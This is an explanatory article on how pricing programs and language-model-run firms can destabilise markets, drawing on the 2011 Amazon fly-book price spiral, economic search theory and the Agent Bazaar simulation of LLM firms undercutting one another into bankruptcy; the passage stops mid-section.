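# Price instability in markets of AI-run firms: can sellers that use language models crash a market?

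## What is price instability, and how can pricing programs cause it?

Price instability means that a market's prices swing widely, or drift far from what the goods cost to supply, even though costs and demand have changed little. Pricing software can cause this on its own. A program that sets one seller's price usually takes rivals' prices as an input, and the rivals' programs then respond to the price it sets, so a small price change can grow as the programs react to one another.

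Online sellers have used pricing programs for well over a decade, and most of these programs follow fixed rules. Researchers are now testing large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read a description of a market and reply with a decision such as a price. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), a simulation study from Princeton University, reported that firms run by LLMs cut prices against one another until most went bankrupt, though not with every model tested. The underlying mechanism is older than language models, and a case from 2011 shows it in its simplest form.

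### The textbook that cost $23 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's fruit fly laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) recalls thinking this was a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both new copies were listed at nearly $2.8 million.

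Eisen then watched the page until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better feedback record to attract a buyer, with a markup large enough to cover buying the book elsewhere if an order came in. Neither program checked whether the resulting price was reasonable.

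The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which was 1.27 times profnath's price, as before. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price had climbed back to $237.19 by 23 April. Repeatedly applying the old multiples to $134.97 gives about $171, $217 and $275, not $237.19, so one of the sellers may have changed a setting.

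The two sellers had built a feedback loop, a system whose output returns as an input. Suppose the rival's price starts at *p*, and the first firm sets its own price at *a* times that, or *a* × *p*. The rival then charges *b* times the first firm's price, or *b* × *a* × *p*, so each round multiplies the rival's price by *a* × *b*. After *n* rounds, that price is *p* × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ. It grows without limit if *a* × *b* is above 1, falls towards zero if *a* × *b* is below 1, and stays the same if *a* × *b* is exactly 1.

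For the fly book, the product is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or 1.2684, so the price rises about 27 per cent a round. Ten rounds multiply it by 10.78, or by 10.7 using the rounded multiples 0.998 and 1.27. The recorded prices match almost exactly. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the more expensive copy's opening price as $2,198,177.95, and the peak is 10.78 times that.

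| Multiple *a* | Multiple *b* | *a* × *b* | Price after ten rounds, from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 (profnath) | 1.270589 (bordeebook) | 1.2684 | $1,078 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 | $100 |
| 0.9983 (profnath) | 0.9983 (a copy of profnath) | 0.9966 | $96.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | $35.85 |

The third row shows what would have happened if profnath had faced a seller using the same rule. The rule that helped push the book past $23 million would have slowly lowered its price, halving it in about 204 rounds. The direction of the price depends on both firms' rules, so nobody can tell from one rule alone whether a market will be stable. The speed depends on how often the programs run. At one round a day, the fly book's price took ten days to rise tenfold. At one round an hour, it would have taken ten hours.

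Some pricing rules subtract a fixed amount from a rival's price instead of multiplying it. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers could set software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. If two sellers use that rule, the price falls by $2 in every round, and a $20 item reaches zero in ten rounds unless someone has set a minimum price.

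### Costs, undercutting and the competitive price

Whether a falling price hurts anyone depends on the sellers' costs. Suppose two stalls sell the same bottled water. Each bottle costs a stall $1, its unit cost (*c*). Each stall also owes $2 a day in rent whether or not it sells anything. This fixed daily cost is its overhead (*f*). Twenty customers come by each day, see both prices and buy one bottle each from the cheaper stall. If the prices match, they split evenly between the stalls. When both stalls charge $2, each sells ten bottles, takes in $20, pays out $12 and keeps $8.

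Now one stall drops its price to $1.90. It sells all twenty bottles, takes in $38, pays out $22 and keeps $16. The neighbour sells nothing and loses $2. Setting a price just below a rival's to take its customers is called undercutting. Here, a ten-cent cut doubles the stall's profit, and the neighbour has the same reason to try $1.80 tomorrow.

Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices and buyers' choices determine how much each firm sells. If the goods are identical and buyers see every price, undercutting stays profitable until the price falls to about $1. Neither stall can then gain by changing its price alone, since a higher price loses every customer and a lower one loses money on every bottle. A price with this property is called the competitive price, or Nash price. Any price that firms hold above it, such as the original $2, is supracompetitive, whether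 the owners agreed on it or each simply refrained from undercutting. If buyers see only some of the prices, or care which stall they buy from, the competitive price is usually somewhat above unit cost.

At $1 a bottle, each stall in the example only recovers what it paid for its ten bottles and still owes the rent, so it loses $2 a day. The competitive price for a single round can therefore slowly bankrupt every seller, and this shortfall is a large part of how price wars ruin firms.

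The theory also doesn't guarantee that sellers will reach the competitive price. The online textbook chapter *Analytical Models* stresses that an equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of choices that no firm wants to change, and should not be mistaken for the result of an adjustment process. Two pricing programs might settle near $1, stop well above it, or fall below it. We can't predict from the equilibrium price which of these will happen, or how widely prices will swing on the way.

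### Volatility, price wars and crashes

January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes CNN as saying that a "robot price war" set off the rise in the fly book's price. That term is wrong, at least in its usual sense, because firms in a price war answer each other's cuts with further cuts, and here both prices went up.

The water stalls example shows how volatility, price wars and crashes differ, though people often confuse the three. Price volatility is how much prices move over time, in either direction. The fly book's price was extremely volatile, but there was no price war and no seller failed. Eisen reports no sale at the inflated prices, and a reader who wanted the book could have bought a used copy for the price of a dinner.

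A price war can also end without driving any seller out of business. If the two stalls cut their prices from $2 to $1.30 and stop there, each still keeps $1 a day, and customers are better off.

In a goods market, a crash is the failure of most firms after a price war. (In a financial market, the word means a sudden, deep fall in an asset's price.) It happens when losses last longer than the firms' cash, which is possible even if the price is steady. Suppose the stalls' price war has ended with the price stuck at $1.10, and each stall now loses $1 a day. If each has $100 left, both will run out of money in a hundred days. Because the price doesn't change during that time, someone watching only for volatility would see nothing wrong.

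A firm's failure can also cause volatility. If one stall starts with $100 and the other with $500, then when the poorer one closes, the survivor has all twenty customers and can charge $3 the next morning. Anyone who reads the price chart without the closure dates could easily think the price jumped before the stall failed.

Studies therefore need to measure price volatility and bankruptcy separately. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten and colleagues track both, defining the bankruptcy rate as the share of firms whose cash falls below zero during the simulation.

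### What a language model changes

An LLM firm is a seller whose prices and stock purchases are chosen by a language model. Each round in Agent Bazaar is one simulated day and begins with a short report to the firm. The report gives the firm's cash, stock and unit cost, and its prices, stock purchases, sales, revenue and expenses over the last few days. It also includes some information about what rivals charged the day before. In a sample prompt from Karten and colleagues, the firm has $1,240.50 in cash, 18 items in stock and a unit cost of $1. The average market price on the previous day was $2.65, the whole market had sold 41 items, and the firm's own price was $2.70.

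The model writes out its reasoning, then returns a price for the day and a quantity of stock to buy. All the firms decide at the same time, so each responds to yesterday's prices. Each simulated customer then compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest of them. The simulation adds each firm's takings to its cash and deducts the stock bill, the overhead and a tax on the cash the firm holds. The stock bill covers everything the firm ordered, sold or not, so a firm can lose money by ordering too much as well as by charging too little. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market for good.

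This procedure has no *a* or *b*. After a few days of watching, Eisen could forecast the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, but nobody, not even its owner, can look up how an LLM firm will respond to a rival's 10 per cent cut. It might match the cut, go lower, hold its price, or produce an argument that the rival is about to run out of money and that waiting is cheaper. The response may change with the wording of the instructions, the events of the last three days, or the choice of model. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, raises the same difficulty about finance. Its *Project Logos*, a trial that compares LLM-based traders with rule-based ones in a simulated financial market, starts from the premise that new kinds of AI may behave in ways existing analytical frameworks do not anticipate well.

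This flexibility could make prices more stable or less stable. A model that reads that a used textbook costs $35 and a new one $3 million has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, a check that both programs pricing the fly book lacked. But falling sales and a cheaper rival are also a clear reason to cut prices, and if every firm in the market runs the same model, they may all reach that conclusion on the same day.

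An experimenter can still measure the response from outside by giving the model the same report many times, with the rival's price 10 per cent lower in half the trials, and comparing the replies. If the firm cuts its price by 12 per cent on average, and its rival responds in the same proportion with a cut of 14.4 per cent, the cuts grow with each exchange. If the firm cuts by only 5 per cent and the rival again responds in the same proportion, the cuts shrink towards zero. The ratio of the firm's cut to the rival's cut that prompted it plays much the same role as *a* × *b* does for fixed rules, although it is only an average and may well shift as prices approach cost or cash runs short.

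### One claim or two?

Karten and colleagues describe their crash as one in which "firms amplify price volatility until the market collapses". This description makes two separate claims, that firms run by language models amplify one another's price movements and that this amplification ruins the market.

Price records are evidence of amplification if a cut by one firm leads the next to make a larger cut, with no change in costs or demand to explain it. Firms' accounts are evidence of ruin if most firms ran out of cash because prices stayed too low for too long. The fly book meets only the first test, while two stalls stuck at $1.10 would meet only the second. Even in a market that meets both, the amplification may not have come before the ruin, since the largest price swings can occur when a lone survivor raises its price after the other firms have failed.

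## How can price cutting ruin most of the sellers in a market?

When one of the two water stalls cut its price, it took every customer, because every customer saw both prices. The goods market in Agent Bazaar has five sellers, and the experimenters choose how many of them each buyer sees. That number determines how sales are split among the sellers, and therefore how quickly an undercut seller runs out of money.

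Karten and colleagues publish the market's rules in enough detail to calculate how price cutting can ruin most of the sellers. The customer counts, break-even prices and survival times below are calculated from those rules, not taken from the simulation's results. They show what happens under the rules to a firm that behaves in a given way, but not how a language model would behave.

### The rules of the simulated market

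Five firms sell one identical good for 365 simulated days, and each starts with $500 in cash. An average of 30 consumers a day come to buy, out of a population of 50. The daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent arrivals, and is between 25 and 35 on about two days in three. Each consumer compares a set number of firms, picked at random, and buys from the cheapest. This number is called the discovery limit, or dlc, and Karten and colleagues ran the market with limits of 1, 3 and 5. The arithmetic here assumes that each consumer buys one item and that the chosen firm has it in stock.

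A firm's profit for the day is

profit = *P* × *S* − *c* × *B* − *f* − *τ* × *C*

*P* is the firm's price and *S* is the number of items it sells, so the first term is its revenue. The firm buys *B* items from its supplier at a unit cost *c* of $1 and pays an overhead *f* of $2 a day. The last term is a tax, where *C* is the firm's cash and the rate *τ* is 5 per cent.

At the start, the tax is by far a firm's largest fixed charge, at $25 on the first day compared with $2 for overhead. A firm with six customers a day would have to charge $5.50 to keep its cash at $500. If it charges less, its cash shrinks at first, even if its margin is healthy. At a price of $2, for example, it clears $4 a day after overhead, and its cash falls from $500 towards $80, the level at which the tax is also $4. The tax can't bankrupt any firm on its own, because it takes only a share of the remaining cash, but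 it does reduce the reserve that would carry a firm through a bad month.

There is some doubt about how the tax works in practice. The profit formula and the parameter list both include it, most naturally as a daily charge. The sample prompt can't confirm the tax, because its firm has $1,240.50 on the third day, in a market whose firms together took in only about $109 the day before. No firm could have reached that balance from $500 in three days, so the prompt must illustrate some other set-up. The documentation for Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar*, an independent open-source version of the study, doesn't mention a tax. The main survival times below therefore appear both with and without it.

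No new firm replaces one that goes bankrupt, and the published rules give a firm no way to close early and keep its remaining money. A firm with no customers can stop buying stock, but it keeps paying overhead until it fails.

### Who gets the customers

With a discovery limit of 1, each consumer sees one firm, picked at random, and buys from it, so each of the five firms sells about six items a day whatever it charges. With a limit of 5, every consumer sees every price, so if the prices all differ, the cheapest firm sells all 30 items.

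With a limit of 3, there are ten possible groups of three firms out of the five. The cheapest firm is in six of those groups and wins all six, which gives it 18 customers. The second-cheapest wins the three groups that include it but not the cheapest, for nine customers. The third-cheapest wins only the group of the three most expensive firms, for three customers. The fourth and fifth sell nothing, because any group of three that includes either of them also includes a cheaper firm.

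A firm's break-even price is its unit cost plus its overhead per item, or 1 + 2/*q* for a firm that sells *q* items a day.

| Discovery limit | Firm's place in the price order | Customers a day | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 6 | $1.33 |
| 3 | Cheapest | 18 | $1.11 |
| 3 | Second | 9 | $1.22 |
| 3 | Third | 3 | $1.67 |
| 3 | Fourth and fifth | 0 | None |
| 5 | Cheapest | 30 | $1.07 |
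| 5 | The other four | 0 | None |

The firm with the lowest price can survive on a margin of 7 or 11 cents, while a firm with an equal share of the market needs 33 cents. When buyers see every offer, the lowest-priced firm can therefore make money at prices from about $1.07 to $1.33, which would ruin all five firms if they shared the customers equally.

The limit also determines how profitable it is to cut prices. Suppose five firms all charge $1.50 and split the customers evenly, and each makes $1 a day after overhead. One firm then drops its price to $1.49. With a limit of 1, it gains no customers and its profit falls to $0.94. With a limit of 3, its sales triple and it makes $6.82, and with a limit of 5, it makes $12.70. Comparison shopping makes undercutting profitable, so the markets Karten and colleagues studied behaved about as one would expect when they became less stable as consumers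 compared more prices, though the researchers call this result counterintuitive.

If consumers sample only firms that are still in business, a limit of 3 prices covers a larger share of the market each time a firm closes. With four firms left, the cheapest gets 22.5 customers on average, the second cheapest gets 7.5 and the others get none. With three left, every consumer sees every price, so the market works exactly as it would with a limit of 5.

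### How long the money lasts

Let *g* be the amount a firm gains or loses in a day before tax. Its cash tomorrow is 0.95 × today's cash + *g*, so a firm that starts with $500 and loses the same amount every day runs out of cash after a fixed number of days.

| What the firm does every day | Daily loss before tax | Days to ruin with the tax | Days to ruin without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells nothing and buys nothing | $2.00 | 51 | 250 |
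| Serves all 30 customers at $0.90 | $5.00 | 35 | 100 |
| Serves all 30 customers at $1.00 | $2.00 | 51 | 250 |
| Serves all 30 customers at $1.05 | $0.50 | 77 | 1,000 |

A firm that sells at unit cost loses $2 a day, the same as a firm that sells nothing. So among firms with equal cash, one that takes the whole market can outlast its idle rivals only if it charges more than unit cost. At $0.90, it runs out of cash by day 35, when its rivals still have about $50 each. At $1.05, it still loses money, but it has about $27 left on day 51, when the other four run out, and from the next day it can charge what it likes.

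Karten and colleagues define a crash as firms undercutting one another below unit cost until every sale makes a loss. In the $1.05 case, four of the five firms failed, which is a crash in the ordinary sense, but no firm sold below unit cost. At $1.10, the leader would make a small profit while the others failed on the same day. An observer who watched only for prices below cost would miss both cases.

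Most of the firms can fail even when prices look safely high. Suppose the discovery limit is 3 and the five firms charge fixed prices of $1.50, $1.60, $1.70, $1.80 and $1.90. The three cheapest firms cover their overhead at first, but the other two sell nothing and fail on day 51. Every consumer then sees all three remaining firms, so the firms at $1.60 and $1.70 lose their customers too. The $1.70 firm fails around day 65 and the $1.60 firm around day 76, leaving only the firm that charges $1.50.

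A firm that has sold nothing for a week will cut its price. Under these rules it is right to, because the firm at $1.80 could earn $6.82 a day by moving to $1.49. Lost sales start the price war here, although people usually describe price wars as the cause of lost sales. The firms at the back of the queue cut their prices to try to avoid the 51 days.

Suppose all five firms do so and take turns being the cheapest, at around $1.20. Over time, each firm averages six customers and earns $1.20 a day before paying $2 in overhead. Even if the price falls no further, all five run out of cash at around day 68, and small differences in luck determine which runs out first.

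Doubling the idle firm's reserve from $500 to $1,000 extends its survival by only 13 days, to 64, because the tax takes most of the extra money before the firm needs it. Without the tax, doubling the reserve would exactly double the survival time. The tax also makes the idle firm fail about five times sooner, which matters a good deal when applying these results to real shops, since they owe no daily tax on money in the bank. Without the tax, the firm that sells to everyone at $1.05 would survive all 365 days, and its four rivals would fail after about 250.

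### Stock that does not sell

A firm can also ruin itself by ordering too much, because it pays for items it doesn't sell. Suppose a firm orders 30 items because it expects to be the cheapest, but a rival's price is a cent lower. With a discovery limit of 3, the firm sells only nine items. At $1.50 each, it takes in $13.50 but spends $30 on stock and $2 on overhead, so it loses $18.50. If it repeated this mistake every day, it would fail on day 17, even though $1.50 is well above the price at which it would break even if it ordered and sold nine items.

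The rules include inventory in the market's state and don't mention spoilage, so the 21 leftover items still have value, and a careful firm would order nothing the next day. But a firm orders before it knows what its rivals will charge that day, and sales are hard to predict when one cent moves nine or more customers from one firm to another.

Leftover stock also gives a firm a reason to sell below cost. Once it has paid $1 for each item, any price above zero brings in cash. For example, a firm with $20 in cash and 18 unsold items fails in eight days if it sells nothing more. If it sells them all at $0.80 each and then sits idle, it lasts 13 days. The sale makes sense for that firm, but a rival that matches the price with newly bought stock loses 20 cents on every item. Below-cost prices in a market like this one may therefore start with a clearance sale by a firm that is already failing.

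### How many prices buyers compare

Economists had worked out much of this by the early 1980s in search theory, the study of markets in which buyers have to find out prices. Its results depend heavily on whether a buyer sees one price or more than one.

Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, considered a market where a shopper can visit only one store at a time. Suppose every store charges $1.50, and shoppers will go to another store only if they expect to save more than 10 cents. A store that raises its price to $1.58 keeps every customer who has walked in. The other stores can do the same, shoppers come to expect $1.58, and a store can then charge $1.66. Diamond proved that, under his assumptions, the price rises in finite time to the level that maximises the firms' joint profits and stays there, even though each firm acts alone.

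A discovery limit of 1 is even harsher on the buyer, who can't try another seller. The published rules also include no price above which a consumer refuses to buy, so they imply no ceiling on prices. Diamond thought the high price depended on some strong assumptions. He expected the price to settle between the competitive level and the joint-profit level if stores known for low prices gradually drew more customers. Agent Bazaar's consumers choose their samples at random every time, so a firm can't build that kind of reputation.

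*Equilibrium Price Dispersion* (Burdett and Judd, 1983) covers the other cases for a market with many firms. If every buyer sees only one price, Diamond's result holds. If every buyer sees at least two, the only equilibrium is a price equal to unit cost. The core of the argument also holds with five firms, because a firm that charges more than $1 sells nothing if the other four charge $1 and every buyer sees at least two prices. Search theory therefore predicts the same steady price of $1 for discovery limits of 3 and 5, and at that price every firm in Agent Bazaar loses $2 a day.

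In a market between the two extremes, some buyers compare prices and others don't. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) studies such a market. Its stores choose prices at random, as a shop might hold sales on unpredictable dates, because rivals could easily undercut a store that always charged the same price. Suppose, in Burdett and Judd's version, that half of the buyers see one price and the other half see two, that nobody pays more than $4, and that the unit cost and the average of six buyers per firm are the same as in Agent Bazaar. Prices then spread out between $2 and $4, and a firm earns the same profit at any price in that range. A firm charging $4 sells only to the three buyers who have seen no other price, and makes $9 before overhead. A firm charging $2 sells to nine buyers and also makes $9.

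All the firms in this market can easily pay their overhead. The average firm covers its $2 a day if at least one buyer in nine sees only one price. By this reckoning, a few such buyers would keep five firms in business, but Agent Bazaar has no such buyers at limits of 3 and 5.

Whether buyers in real markets keep comparing prices depends on why they compare. Burdett and Judd also let buyers decide how many prices to collect, at a cost for each. The price then can't stay at unit cost. If every firm charged the unit cost of $1, nobody would pay to see a second price, and firms would be free to charge more. A fixed discovery limit removes this correction, because Agent Bazaar's consumers go on comparing three or five firms even when the prices are a cent apart.

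Diamond's single high price also disappears when one seller is large. Menzio and Trachter (2015) kept his shoppers, who see one seller at a time, but had them run into the large seller more often than into any of the small ones. Sellers again posted a range of prices. In all of these models except the two extremes, different prices for the same good are normal. If firms draw a new price every morning, the price chart will look jumpy even though nothing is going wrong.

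### Cycles of undercutting

All these predictions are equilibria, and Burdett and Judd leave to later work whether firms would reach them. Firms that set prices by trial and error, each reacting to what the others last charged, can behave quite differently in the same market.

Suppose all five firms start just under $4 in the earlier market, where half of the buyers see one price and half see two. One firm cuts its price slightly and gains customers, then another goes a little lower, and the price keeps falling until it nears $2. At that point the cheapest firm makes $9 from nine customers, and it would make the same $9 by going back to $4 and selling only to the three customers who don't compare prices. Below $2, going back to $4 earns more, so one firm does. The others see that they can raise their prices to just below $4 and still be cheaper, and the price cutting starts again. The price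 keeps cycling between $4 and $2, but no firm fails, because even at the bottom a firm with only its three non-comparing customers clears about $1 a day after overhead.

Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart found this pattern in the late 1990s, when they simulated online markets in which buyers used price-comparison programs (shopbots) and sellers used pricing programs (pricebots). In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), pricebots that always set the price that would earn the most right away, given their rivals' current prices, fell into repeated price wars, with long runs of small cuts followed by a sudden jump. A simpler program, which ignored its rivals and kept moving its price in one direction as long as its profits rose, kept prices higher, so sellers using it did better as a group than sellers whose programs used more information and calculated better.

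Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988, in the second part of *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly*, that far-sighted firms can produce cycles too. In their model, two firms take turns setting a price, and buyers all go to the cheaper one. The model allows two kinds of outcome. In one, the price stays fixed well above cost, because each firm expects that a cut would start a price war. In the other, the firms undercut each other step by step until the price is so low that one of them raises it, and the other then raises its own price to just below that. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described a similar pattern in the nineteenth century. When the price is at its lowest, each firm would rather the other raised it first, because the firm that does so loses its sales until its rival moves.

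A cycle seems unlikely to keep going in Agent Bazaar at limits of 3 or 5. The pricebots go back up because they can still sell to buyers who see only one price, but here every buyer sees several, so a firm that jumps to $4 alone sells nothing that day. Its only reason to raise its price would be the one in Maskin and Tirole's model, the hope that the others will follow. At a price of exactly $1, a firm loses nothing by trying this, since it loses $2 a day whether it sells or not. But the move works only if enough rivals read yesterday's prices the same way and raise theirs too, which is less likely with five firms than with two. A language model might manage it, since it can reason about what a rival is trying to do. Each firm also has only about 51 days to work it out, a deadline that neither the pricebots nor Maskin and Tirole's firms faced, because firms in those models cannot run out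 of money.

### Why overhead leads to a shake-out

In textbook Bertrand competition, firms have no fixed costs, so they can stay in business indefinitely at a price equal to unit cost. The water stalls couldn't, because they also had to pay rent, but the rent didn't discourage undercutting. A firm owes its fixed costs whatever price it charges, so on any given morning the best reply to a rival at $1.20 is still $1.19.

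Thirty customers at a price *P* bring in 30 × (*P* − 1) dollars above the cost of the goods. Each firm needs $2 of that, so the market can support 15 × (*P* − 1) firms. That is five firms at $1.33, three at $1.20, one at $1.07, and none at $1. Burdett and Judd similarly remark, in discussing entry, that firms cannot recover a fixed sum at a competitive price, however many customers each firm has, because each customer contributes nothing toward it.

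In Diamond's market, the price stays fixed and the number of firms adjusts. He considered what happens if setting up a store costs money and high profits attract new sellers. Each new store takes an equal share of the shoppers without changing the price, and entry stops once stores only just earn back their set-up cost. When buyers compare prices, however, the price falls first, and this reduces the number of firms.

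Price cutting would do less damage if firms could shut down and stop paying their costs. Four of the five could then leave with their savings. The last could charge about $1.07, which would cover its costs, and any newcomer that undercut it would lose money. In Agent Bazaar, firms have to stay until they are broke, and by then no outside firm is left to compete with the survivor. The survivor gets all 30 customers and can raise its price and keep it high.

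## What happened when language models ran five competing firms?

Most of the firms failed under two of the three leading commercial models tested, and the price in those markets ended at more than three times unit cost. Karten and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each run the five firms in an experiment they named The Crash. When each consumer compared three prices, Gemini's firms did worst and GPT's did somewhat better. All of Sonnet's firms were still trading after a year.

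### How the experiment worked

A firm's morning report covered its own accounts for the last three days and the market's average price and total sales. The model had up to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for its reasoning, price and stock order. All five firms in a market used the same model, so the results show how each model fares against copies of itself. A market with two Gemini firms and three Sonnet firms could end quite differently.

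A firm that sees only its last three daily reports has a short record for judging a price war. If prices fall by 2 per cent a day, the reports show a drop of a few cents, but not that the good sold for $2 a month ago. A firm that raises its price in the hope that its rivals will follow also has little time to see whether they do, because the evidence drops out of its reports within days.

Each run lasted 365 days, or 1,825 decisions if all five firms survived. The researchers varied the discovery limit (1, 3 or 5) and the number of firms instructed to hold their price above cost (0, 1, 3 or 5). They ran each combination with three seeds, numbers that fix the simulation's random draws, for a total of 36 runs per model. In nine of those runs, no firm had the price instruction. The results below come from the three of those nine runs with a discovery limit of 3.

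| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Firms that failed, out of 15 | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.94 |

Unit cost is $1, so the last column is also the price in dollars.

### How the Gemini and GPT markets ended

The failure counts show more than the averages about how individual markets ended. Thirteen of the 15 Gemini-run firms failed across three markets of five, so the failures must have split 5, 4 and 4 or 5, 5 and 3. At least one market therefore lost every seller, and all three lost most of them. Karten and colleagues report that a single surviving firm controlled supply in most of these runs. This fits the 5, 4 and 4 split better, because it leaves one firm in each of two markets, although a market that eventually lost all five firms could also have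 had a single survivor for a while.

The two monopolies developed as one would expect from the market's rules. Firms undercut one another, those that sell nothing fail first, and once its rivals are gone, the survivor has no reason to keep its price low.

The empty market needs a different explanation, because a lone firm with 30 customers a day is hard to bankrupt. It would have to charge less than about $1.07 or order far more stock than it could sell. More likely, the last few firms were still competing at a loss when they ran out of money at about the same time.

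An empty market also makes the average final price harder to interpret, because no firm is left to post a price. If the Gemini average of $3.42 covers only the two markets that still had a seller, those sellers charged $3.42 on average. If it also counts the empty market at its last posted price, and that price was around $1.20, the other two markets must have averaged about $4.53. The surviving firms' markup could therefore be much higher than the published figure.

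Karten and colleagues call these prices "monopolist-level", which describes who charged them and doesn't mean they were the most profitable prices available. The rules set no ceiling on prices, so a lone survivor could have charged $50 and still sold 30 items a day. The averages ended below $4, which suggests that the models had some idea of a reasonable markup and didn't test how much they could charge. The size of the final markup therefore reflects the models more than the market, though a human shopkeeper might do the same.

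Ten of the 15 GPT firms failed across the three runs. However those failures were divided, at least two of the three markets lost most of their firms, which is enough to count as a crash. But five firms survived, so some markets may have ended with two or more sellers, all charging high prices. GPT's final price is slightly above Gemini's even though fewer GPT firms failed, so a high final price doesn't prove that only one firm was left.

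GPT's firms may simply charge more. In markets where each consumer saw only one price and some or all of the firms had the price-holding instruction, GPT's prices ended between 2.57 and 2.96 times cost, and Gemini's between 1.46 and 1.61. Karten and colleagues attribute this to a more aggressive pricing strategy, meaning one that aims for higher prices.

### Why Sonnet's firms survived

Sonnet's firms finished at an average price of $1.94, and their prices hardly moved (volatility was 0.04). That price is nearly double the unit cost, although Karten and colleagues describe it as near cost. It is also well above $1.33, the price at which five firms break even if they share the customers equally. At $1.94, each firm with an equal share earns $3.64 a day after overhead. The price is supracompetitive by the standard of search theory, which predicts a price of $1 when every buyer compares several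 sellers.

Any of Sonnet's firms could have roughly quadrupled its profit, at least for a day, by undercutting the others by one cent. If all five charge $1.94 and one drops to $1.93, its sales triple to 18 and its profit rises from $3.64 to $14.74. Yet the price stayed where it was, so either the firms made no such cuts or their cuts didn't set off a price war.

Since no firms went bankrupt, they also can't have kept the same order from cheapest to most expensive. The fourth and fifth cheapest firms sell nothing, so a firm that stayed in either place would fail within the year, with or without the cash tax. All 15 Sonnet firms must have spent enough time among the cheapest, or charged exactly the same prices as their rivals. This is fairly easy at a price of $1.94, because a firm needs only a little over two sales a day to cover its overhead.

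The published results don't establish why Sonnet behaved this way. It may have reasoned that a cut would provoke its rivals, or it may have picked an ordinary retail markup and seen no need to change it. Under the first explanation, Sonnet should be more willing to cut prices when it can't see its rivals' prices or when the simulation is about to end, while under the second, neither condition should affect its pricing.

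Sonnet was not stable in every market either. Its volatility reached 5.60, the highest that Karten and colleagues report for any of the three models, when consumers compared all five firms and one firm had the instruction to hold its price. A ranking based on the table above would therefore be a poor guide to how the models would do where buyers compare more prices.

### Did volatility come before the failures?

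Karten and colleagues claim that firms amplify volatility until the market collapses. This can be true only if prices swing more and more widely while most of the firms are still in business. In their conclusion, they instead write that destructive undercutting leads to collapse, which requires only that prices stay too low for too long.

The study gives one volatility figure for each setting, covering whole runs, so it can't show whether the swings came before or after firms failed. Day-by-day charts of the Gemini markets plot the average price, the number of active firms and the number of orders filled. Karten and colleagues connect the high prices and large volatility in these markets to the lone surviving firm. On that evidence, the biggest swings came after most of the firms had failed. Smaller swings may have come earlier, but the charts don't plot volatility itself, and the researchers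 don't describe it rising before the first bankruptcies.

In the study, σ stands for volatility. It is the usual symbol for a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average. The symbol alone doesn't show whether those values are the market's average price on different days, one firm's price on different days, or different firms' prices on the same day. The examples below assume the first, in dollars. They are calculations from the market's rules, with the cash tax charged daily, not results from the simulation.

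| Price path | What happens to the firms | σ |
|---|---|---|
| All five charge $1.20 until they fail | All run out of cash around day 68 | $0.00 |
| All five start at $2 and cut by 2 per cent a day | All run out of cash on day 52 | $0.38 |
| The price is $1.20 for 70 days, then a lone survivor charges $3.42 for the rest of the year | Four fail | $0.87 |

Only the path with the highest volatility has a surviving firm. A single price rise after the price war produces more than twice the volatility of a price war that destroys the whole market, and a market can also lose all its firms with no volatility.

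The second path shows that a price war doesn't need amplification either, which would require each cut to be larger than the one that prompted it. Every cut on this path is smaller than the one before, falling from 4 cents at first to about 2 cents a day when the price is near $1. The price still drops below the equal-share break-even point after about three weeks and below unit cost after about five. The firms could follow this path by pricing 2 per cent below the previous day's market average, which appears in their reports.

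Falling prices are also unlikely to produce a very large σ. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so a price that moves between zero and $4 can't have one above $2. Sonnet's figure of 5.60 would therefore mean that the average price ranged over at least $11.20 in some run. Undercutting from $2 or $3 can't produce such a range, so the price must have risen above $11 at some point. If σ has one of the other two meanings, the same arithmetic applies to the prices of individual firms.

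When firms fail, the average price can change even if no firm changes its own price. For example, if five firms charge fixed prices of $1.50, $1.60, $1.70, $1.80 and $1.90, the average is $1.70, and it drops to $1.60 when the two most expensive firms close. On a chart of the average price, this looks like a price cut that follows the failures. Establishing whether price cuts or failures came first would require each firm's price history and closing date.

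The results are therefore stronger evidence that language models can ruin the firms they run than that they amplify volatility. With two of the three models, most firms ran out of money in markets where costs never changed and demand varied only at random. The evidence on volatility mainly reflects how a surviving firm behaved once it had no competitors.

### Does comparing more prices cause more failures?

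Karten and colleagues found that bankruptcies became more common as the discovery limit rose. They offer two explanations. One is that consumers who compare more firms buy more from the cheapest, and the other is that firms that see more of their rivals' prices undercut them harder. Crow's senior thesis, an earlier version of the study that Princeton dates to April 2026, describes the crash as "counterintuitively exacerbated by greater market price visibility".

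The first explanation is that, under the rules, a price cut wins more customers when each consumer compares more firms. A firm can notice this from its own sales without seeing any rival's price, and after a day with no customers it has reason to cut its price.
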